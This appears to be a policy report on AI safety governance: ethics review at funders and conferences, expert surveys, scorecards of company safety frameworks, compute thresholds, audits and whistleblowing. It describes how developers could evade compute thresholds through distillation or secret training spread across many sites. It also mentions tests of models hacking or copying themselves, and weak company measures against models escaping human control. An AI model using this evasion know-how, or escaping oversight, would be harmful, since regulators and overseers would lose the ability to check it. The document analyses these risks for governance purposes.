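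A national funder would be harder to avoid. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme put every proposal on its main funding list through an ethics procedure, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, so the approach can work on a much larger scale than one university. In 2022, the US Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) two years to start requiring proposals to include ethical and societal considerations, where applicable. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 19052 (Research ethics)*, lets applicants state that they see no foreseeable risks. In September 2024, the month after the deadline, the NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2024) still asked for advice on how to respond.

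Prunkl and colleagues point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that funding applications tend to ask about benefits to the public, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. Applicants who disclose a danger may also lose funding to those who don't.

### NeurIPS, from impact statements to a checklist

Conferences can influence AI research through what they require of papers, because researchers publish much of their best work at a few of them. A paper at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) can establish a young researcher's career. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes.

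The conference gave authors little guidance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) cites research in which authors were confused about how reviewers would judge the statements and wanted examples. The paper also examines 300 statements and finds that they varied in how specific and how certain they were, and discussed effects on privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst et al., 2021) then collected all 1,898 statements so that others could compare authors by subject, country and employer. Authors could meet the requirement with a paragraph written just before the deadline, and neither study could show whether writing a statement had changed anyone's research.

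In 2021 NeurIPS moved to a checklist and a fuller ethics review. That year it accepted several papers only on ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds.

The 2026 rules no longer require a separate section on impact. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to consider possible harms and to fill in the checklist, which covers reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. Under its guidelines, the organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. But according to the handbook, a "no" answer is typically not a reason for reviewers to reject a paper. The firm minimum is therefore to answer the questions, whatever the answers. One advantage is that authors who admit a problem don't automatically suffer for it.

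The NeurIPS code of ethics contains a few prohibitions. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it says that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with the necessary safeguards. Reviewers can flag a paper that may breach the code, and ethics reviewers then comment on it. The ethics reviewers can't reject the paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says it invited revised versions of papers rejected in this way.

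### What happens after an ethics flag

The best evidence of whether such reviews change research comes from another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethics review between 2022 and 2026. They traced 446 that were withdrawn or rejected and later appeared elsewhere in a new version.

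| What changed in the new version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible that bears on the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some of the 76 papers with real changes added safety tests, removed details identifying people or restricted access to data. In 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues also read the whole exchange between authors and reviewers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

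The 17% could understate or overstate the effect of the flags. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag and papers that ICLR accepted. It also has no comparison group, and some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes without a flag. A flag is often one reviewer's opinion, and authors are sometimes right to leave their research unchanged when the objection is mistaken. Still, if flags regularly redirected research, more than a sixth of these papers should have changed after being flagged.

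Authors who ignore a valid concern may escape it by resubmitting elsewhere, because usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised it. If each of four new reviewers has a 10% chance of spotting the problem, all four will miss it about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the same concern again. This would take little effort and would remove the advantage of trying another conference.

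A rule about publication takes effect late, because by the time a reviewer reads a paper, the authors have usually collected the data, built the system and run the experiments. Such a rule could not have contained the hacking test that reached Hugging Face, for example, because any paper about it would have come months later. Rejection also doesn't keep a paper secret, since NeurIPS lets authors post their work online before or during review. If they release an open-weight model with it, nobody can take the model back.

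Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while the authors can still change their plans. The requirement would then apply at a stage closer to the one the NIH chose. But conference organizers don't know who is planning an experiment until the authors contact them, and a team could run the experiment before submitting its plan. A funder is better placed to ask for an ethics submission because it sees the proposal before it pays.

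### A proposed standard for safety claims

Conferences are better placed to set a minimum standard for evidence. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argued in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026) that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. A paper on image recognition usually comes with its code and test images, while a company that reports that its model gives "no meaningful help with biological weapons" may publish neither the test questions nor the pass mark.

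The proposal covers published claims that governments or buyers are likely to rely on. The claims must be about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about how well its developer has reduced risks to society. A test score counts as a safety claim only when the paper uses it to argue that a model is ready for release, is below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

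A model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, or 10²⁶, the Californian one. The higher threshold is redundant because meeting either is enough. A smaller model also counts if the paper reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as hacking on its own or copying itself. This second route matters for the proposal's worked example, an invented model called Frontier-7B, because a model with seven billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁵ operations.

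Authors would list every safety claim in an inventory. They would state which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards switched on and in what setting, and how uncertain the result is. The evidence for each claim would then fall into one of three tiers, as in the worked example:

| Claim about the invented model | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
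| Training raised refusals on a public test from 71% to 94% | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| The model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private questions about weapons | A confidential panel | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Ninety days of monitoring showed no rise in incidents | Nobody outside the developer | Background only |

Publishing a test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Under the middle tier, outsiders would therefore read the material in confidence, as medical ethics boards read patients' records, and publish only a statement on whether it supports the claim. If even that is too dangerous, the authors may still mention the result but can't use it to argue that the model is safe enough to release. This seems right, because readers can't check secret evidence, even when a developer has excellent reasons for withholding it.

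Even under confidential review, reviewers could leak the material, and few people are both expert enough to judge it and independent of the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose choosing academics and staff of government AI institutes, excluding anyone who has worked with the authors in the previous five years, and logging all access. These precautions would help, but each extra copy of a dangerous test increases the risk of theft. Reviewers could instead read it on the developer's machines, but this would give the developer more control over what they see.

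In the scheme's first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to the checklist, and most authors would need to answer only one. It would then test the confidential panel on at most five papers a year. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing their tier. Authors who claimed confidentiality in bad faith would face rejection.

Critics can also object that companies don't need NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That is true of their research papers, but it applies less to the reports they publish when they release a model, where many of the most important safety claims appear. Companies won't delay a valuable product for months while a conference reviews its evidence. A regulator could use the inventory and the three tiers for those reports and, unlike a conference, require them before the release.

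## What experts call essential and how companies score

In April and May 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework, the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 specialists to answer a survey about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one people (55%) replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how they rated 50 short statements about what these companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

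Seven practices each had the support of 98% of respondents: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits of models, hiring outside red teams, restricting how people can use powerful models, monitoring models after release, and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it. A majority backed 49 of the 50 statements.

Non-response can't explain the majority support for outside audits. If 50 of the 51 respondents supported audits and all 41 people who didn't reply opposed them, 54% of those invited would still be in favour.

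Respondents were least keen on involving rivals. Telling other labs before releasing a powerful model averaged 0.4, and letting those labs' researchers examine it first averaged 0.7. A ban on releasing models much more capable than any existing one averaged 0.6 and drew the most opposition, from 16% of respondents, or about six people. Treating internal use like public release averaged 1.0, near the bottom of the list. That looks too low after the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

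Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements drew more agreement because they were worded abstractly. One person who strongly supports outside audits may want two auditors to spend a week with the finished model, while another may want twenty auditors with six months and the power to block its release. The statements also didn't specify when companies should start. The survey lists subjects for a safety baseline but doesn't define what a company must do to meet it on any of them.

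The choice of respondents matters too. The researchers invited people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind. Company staff were more favourable on average (1.54) than academics (1.16), even though their employers would have to pay for the measures. However, the staff were invited as safety specialists and may not share the priorities of the executives who set release dates.

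### The 2025 survey on thresholds

A larger survey dealt more directly with pass marks. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to judge 98 statements about thresholds, the points beyond which a developer needs extra precautions (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Of those invited, 166 took part, though many skipped questions.

| Statement | Average answer (−2 to 2) |
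|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The last option was the least popular of all 98 statements, and it is close to what California's SB 53 allows.

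Opinions varied most on whether some thresholds should depend on training computation. Supporters liked that outsiders can check the figure and that it spares small companies. Critics thought it was a crude proxy for danger, that companies could game it, and that it would soon be out of date. Most agreed that computation should not be the only test of whether a model is too dangerous.

On average, people in the private sector slightly opposed even using computation to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). The private-sector figure may come from only about a dozen answers, since all five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report are multiples of one twelfth.

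Respondents were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule against releasing a model whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, mainly because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They strongly supported (1.27) stopping development and release when a model crosses a "red line", meaning it has an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Preferring an absolute limit on abilities to one on estimated risk makes sense while the estimates are so uncertain, but someone still has to show that a test can detect the ability.

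This sample was skewed differently. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the rest to prominent researchers at leading institutions. Almost half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so sceptics could object only in the comments, as a few did. Neither survey is a poll of AI researchers in general, and neither should be cited as the profession's consent to a particular law.

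### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, examined the same twelve companies' frameworks that METR had compared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026) grades how fully each framework meets 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider".

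OpenAI's grade for its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, shows how the scores combine. It received 50% for describing the limit in words, 10% for partly expressing it in numbers, and 0% for stating both the probability and the severity of harm, an average of 20%. This average counts for four-fifths of the risk-tolerance score. The process for choosing the limit, on which OpenAI scored 0%, counts for the rest, so the risk-tolerance score is 16%. That score counts for 35% of the risk-analysis score, and OpenAI's 34% for putting the limit into practice counts for 65%, which gives 28%. OpenAI scored 32%, 38% and 35% in the other three groups, so its overall score was 33%.

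| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low, but they measure companies against an ideal that older industries took decades to approach, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company is 18% safe. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational.

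The frameworks were weakest on the search for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Nine companies scored zero for searching before release, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance. The median score for measures to keep a model from escaping human control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, a gap that would be easy to fix.

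The 54% in the last row, three times the median, is what a company would score if it copied the best provision in any framework for each criterion. Some of the good ideas come from companies that aren't among the leaders. Naver promised to test its models every three months, or whenever their performance rose sixfold, and Cohere had the clearest method for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. But a company far from the frontier can make a strict promise more easily, since it may never have to keep it.

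Governance has the most room for quick improvement. Other industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now, and a regulator could require every developer to appoint a risk officer next month. Risk analysis is harder to improve because even the combined framework would score only 39%, and no developer has a sound numerical limit that a regulator could tell the others to copy.

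The scores can also be set beside the 2023 survey, although the wording of the two doesn't match exactly:

| Practice | Experts' average in 2023 (−2 to 2) | Median framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks of models | 1.8 | 10% |
| Pausing when a model is too dangerous | 1.6 | 25% |
| Risk committee on the board | 1.4 | 0% |
| Chief risk officer | 1.4 | 0% |
| Internal audit team | 1.3 | 0% |

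The experts supported all five practices, but most companies had promised little or nothing in writing on the last three. The first row uses Stelling and colleagues' criterion of whether outsiders repeat a company's tests, which is narrower than an audit.

### Comparison with technical standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with international risk management standards, without giving grades. The standards included ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation; ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI; and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

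The main complaint was that companies rarely explain how a test result translates into a risk. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An AI company might instead use a threshold such as "expert-level hacking", without saying how likely a disaster becomes once a model reaches it. It is also unclear whether one company's "High" level for hacking represents as much danger as its "High" level for biological weapons.

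Under the standards, organisations should justify their limits, provide enough staff and money for managing risk, and check whether existing precautions work. According to a guide to safety standards, they should also assess risk before and after adding safeguards. Microsoft does this, but Ziosi and colleagues found it less common elsewhere.

In other respects, the frameworks are ahead of the standards. Some use a quick test to decide whether a model needs a thorough one, and some plan for outsiders to stress-test the model. Neither practice appears often in the standards. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and a developer may release a dozen models in that time.

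Combining the two would help, but ISO 31000, like SB 53, lets each organisation choose its own criteria for judging risk, so following the standard doesn't set a safety baseline that limits risk.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. In the summer 2026 edition, a panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and American school grades from A+ to F:

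| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Sharing information | B+ | 0 |

Anthropic came first overall with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the previous edition, in December 2025, covered eight companies and that five of the leading ones answered the institute's questionnaire for the first time.

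A company can rise in a safety ranking while weakening its safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth. It may have improved in other areas, or its rivals may have declined more, but its new rank doesn't show that it meets any particular standard.

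### What the scorers can and cannot see

Stelling and colleagues graded companies only on their published frameworks, so a precaution that a company keeps private counts as absent. A company with excellent unpublished security could fairly dispute its grade. They reply that companies ought to publish such practices, which is reasonable for the existence of a risk committee but less so for the details of a defence against spies.

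The opposite error, giving a company too much credit, is more worrying. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The framework still earned credit for the commitments written in it. Stelling and colleagues also graded whether a company had a procedure, not how good the procedure was, so a developer could score well for having a clear danger threshold even if it was set so high that no model would ever cross it.

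The ranking excludes companies that had not published a framework in time. Mistral and MiniMax therefore have no score, although they had signed the Seoul commitments, while Cohere published a framework and came last. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's.

Different scorers can rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit about how a disaster might happen. AI Lab Watch, a website that also uses other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

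The ranking also depends on the weights. Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point because of its lead in governance, which counts for a quarter of the total. If governance counted for less than about 19%, with the other three groups sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Nobody has evidence on which weights best predict fewer accidents, so small differences between companies deserve little attention.

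### Why a good score is not a pass

When scores are added up, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A safety baseline doesn't allow this, because a company has to meet every requirement. No company in the index got above a D+ for existential safety, so Anthropic's overall C+ must include a D+ or lower in that area. If the panel had required at least a C in every area, all nine companies would have failed.

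The same is true of the framework scores. Under the published weights, a company that gave no numbers for its risk tolerance and had no policy of halting development could still score about 92% if it did everything else perfectly. Those omissions would have little effect on the score but would matter a great deal to a regulator trying to stop a dangerous model.

Suppose a regulator instead required at least 50% on each of three criteria: a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, outside auditing, and precisely described security measures. The pass mark is invented, but the scores are from Stelling and colleagues:

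| Company | Overall | Halting | Outside audit | Security measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 75% | 50% | Pass |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Pass |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% | 50% | Fail |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 50% | 90% | Fail |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 10% | 0% | Fail |

Amazon described its security in more detail than any other company, but that can't make up for its weak promise to halt, so it would fail. The other seven companies would fail too.

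Anthropic's pass is out of date because Stelling and colleagues graded its May 2025 policy, written before the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The halting criterion is worth 3.25% of the total, so a zero there would lower Anthropic's score by only about 1.6 points and leave it in the top two. But under the pass mark, any halting grade below 50% would make it fail.

Scores are still useful for comparing companies and for showing a company what its competitors already do. They suit a safety goal, where any improvement counts. A regulator enforcing a minimum would need to identify the few criteria every company must meet. It would also need to check each company's conduct, because xAI's promise to publish test results would have passed a review of documents alone.

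## Why a baseline is hard to enforce across many independent developers

The scorecards cover companies that publish safety frameworks, but a mandatory baseline also has to reach developers that publish none. It can fail in four ways: the rule may not cover them, they may release a model that nobody can recall, their violations may go unnoticed, or they may work in a country without such a rule.

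### Coverage: thresholds that miss capable models

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to Longterm Wiki. The American threshold of 10²⁶ catches fewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts only the largest training runs above it, and only as "likely". Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives figures for four well-known models:

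| Model | Training operations | Above the EU threshold? | Above the American states' threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates. The state laws could still cover OpenAI, because one larger model is enough to bring a company under them. But regulators would struggle to settle a dispute about such a figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own numbers and had no independent way to check them.

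A fixed threshold also loses meaning as training becomes more efficient, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the number of operations needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today:

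| Yearly fall in operations needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it drops to the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The American threshold would miss new models with this capability almost immediately, because they start exactly at the threshold. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of using finished models to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That estimate is separate from the table's figures, which measure the work of training models.

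Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a twofold to sixfold improvement per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works, reaches its higher figure by giving some capability levels more weight than others.

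*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower erosion. It attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more when a developer uses more computation. Epoch AI describes one comparison in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Small developers may therefore gain less than the tenfold figure suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, far below any legal threshold.

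The largest companies will stay covered by a compute threshold. Computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The models that fall below the threshold will be smaller ones that match the capabilities of frontier models from a year or two earlier.

Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques: adapting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and letting a finished model work for longer on each answer. The European threshold counts only training computation, so the last technique does not count toward it. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation.

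The best remedy is a second trigger based on what a model can do. A regulator could require a short, inexpensive test for any model above 10²⁴ operations and impose the full duties only on those that show dangerous abilities. This would have required a test of DeepSeek-V3 without burdening every university group. The regulator would also need the power to lower the 10²⁴ figure. In the final version of SB 53, California's legislators instead removed the attorney general's rulemaking power, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

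*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a November 2026 state report that recommended state baseline standards for all AI companies. These would cover companies that narrower rules leave out, but they would have to differ by risk, because a list of rules short enough for a three-person start-up to follow would require almost nothing of OpenAI.

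### Release: models that nobody can recall

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in December 2026 they were some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long the safeguards on a closed model can protect the public. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to help with a weapon, and open-weight models are six months behind. By July anyone could download a model with the same ability, however well the closed model's developer guards it.

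Before releasing its model, Moonshot tried to reduce the risk of cyberattacks by removing material about them from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

Leaving material out of training has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals regains access to the knowledge, whereas a user of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to supply the missing material through further training. But much of hacking is ordinary programming, which may be why the score stayed so high. The method might work better for a rare pathogen, where less of the knowledge comes from general skill.

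Published weights are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which someone could copy in under a day over a 100-megabit home connection. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it.

Any test before a model's weights are released has to cover what users can do to the model afterwards. An assessor could spend a fixed budget trying to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harm. The developer would be allowed to publish the weights only if the altered model stayed below a set danger limit.

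Such a test could take place between a model's release and the publication of its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October but did not publish the weights until 4 November. During those 12 days, the company could still have switched the model off. A rule could require a longer interval and make publication depend on the test result. The wait would hamper researchers who study open models, though much less than a ban would.

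### Training spread over many sites

Inspectors can find a frontier data centre by its size and electricity use. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could split training among many small groups of chips. Each group would train its own copy of the model for a while, then exchange compressed updates with the others over the internet.

Rahman modelled a well-funded developer trying this in secret. Each site has the power of no more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, with an ordinary 100-megabit connection, and the developer has up to two years:

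| Operations | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Operations a normal data centre would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Evasion is cheap at the European threshold and very expensive at the American one. At 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have to hide about 75,000 chips, and a normal data centre could train an equally good model with a fifth of the computation. The estimates for thousands of sites go well beyond published experiments, so the true cost could be higher, or lower as methods improve.

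Current laws count the total operations used to train a model, so splitting up the training makes a breach harder to find but doesn't exempt anyone. Most of the duties California imposes apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company of that size would have trouble hiding the training. Splitting up training is a bigger threat to an international ban on large training runs, because a government might be hiding them.

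Rahman proposes that governments require owners to register groups of chips by memory as well as speed. Small sites have little memory, which forces the developer to train a small model for far too long, and a tighter memory limit would worsen this problem for the developer. Rahman also recommends tracking chips, checking company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be the most useful at large scale, since it would be hard to run 4,706 secret sites without many people knowing.

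### Detection: who counts as an auditor

Most developers don't hide their data centres, but a regulator still has to check whether their claims about their models are true. California passed two laws in September 2026 to make outside checks more reliable. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

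According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the July version of the bill had a "minimum compliance standard" for whether a model meets state law and an "advanced safety standard" for whether it does substantially better. An audit against the minimum standard can check only what the law requires, so under SB 53 it would only hold a developer to the limits it chose for itself, as in Illinois. An audit against the advanced standard would assess whether the risk was appropriate, but the bill created no liability just for failing it.

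The two laws also do not require developers to hire an auditor. The state's November report recommends requiring outside testing at every stage from training to release. It also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The legislature would have to enact these recommendations.

Another weakness is that some audits are due before California's registry has to open. The deadline for opening it is 1 January 2029, when the state will bar unregistered people from doing the audits the registry covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois requires its first audits a year earlier, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to appoint auditors by the end of 2026. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up implementation of both California laws.

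The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. This objection is fair for technical tests, which may soon be out of date. It is weaker for rules on conflicts of interest, because it is already clear without new AI tests that a company shouldn't audit controls it designed.

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist. The White House accord has the same problem. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may assess a company or what independence means, and warns that two companies could both keep its promise with assessments of very different quality. Another auditor, in Federal News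 Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also argues for rules, saying they would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

Both writers work for firms that could gain from strict qualifications, especially if the rules favoured established auditors over small research groups. But Desai doesn't claim that auditing experience is enough. The job requires both a technical evaluator's knowledge of how to attack a model and a traditional auditor's knowledge of how to examine records and company controls, so a mixed team would probably do it best.

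It is harder to make auditors independent because developers pay them. An auditor whose main client is one of the six signatories could lose most of its income by writing a damaging report. Anthropic proposed in June that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer, yet its leaked October draft would have let them certify themselves. A better system would have developers pay into a common fund and let the regulator choose the auditor, so that the auditor's income would not depend on one developer's goodwill.

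### Detection: what employees can report

Employees can warn regulators about problems that auditors never see. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

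The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to protect secrets, including details that could help someone steal a model, and an employee who mishandles them may deserve to be fired. But evaluators get much of their information from employees, so uncertainty about what employees may discuss is harmful even if OpenAI's account is correct.

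Suppose 20 employees know of a breach and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to 33%.

SB 53's whistleblower protection may not help in a case like this, because much of an evaluator's work concerns ordinary test results that nobody yet considers alarming. Legislators could also protect honest communication with an approved assessor. Each company would give its staff a written list of what they must not share, and it could not fire employees over these conversations if they kept to the list.

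### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to use their new powers. California's took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission's in August, and a serious investigation could easily take longer than the time that has passed since then.

In 2026, the US government moved to hold back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably mattered far more to the companies than a $1 million fine would have. But this was licensing without rules, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained, rather than enforcement of a baseline.

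### Jurisdiction: China's rules and the gaps elsewhere

China has had a compulsory check before release since 2023, which the American states still lack. Companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain. However, the assessment mainly concerns matters such as "core socialist values", discrimination and individual rights. The documents that deal with catastrophe are voluntary:

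| Chinese measure | Compulsory? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | Content, fairness and individual rights |
| Basic security standard, 2025 | No, recommended | 31 risks, including content and reliability |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated 2025 | No | Broad, including weapons and loss of human control |
| Companies' safety commitments, 2024 and 2025 | No | Testing before release and, since 2025, misuse in high-risk areas |
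| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | No | "Red lines" for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control |

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the first version of the commitments. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it didn't publish the results.

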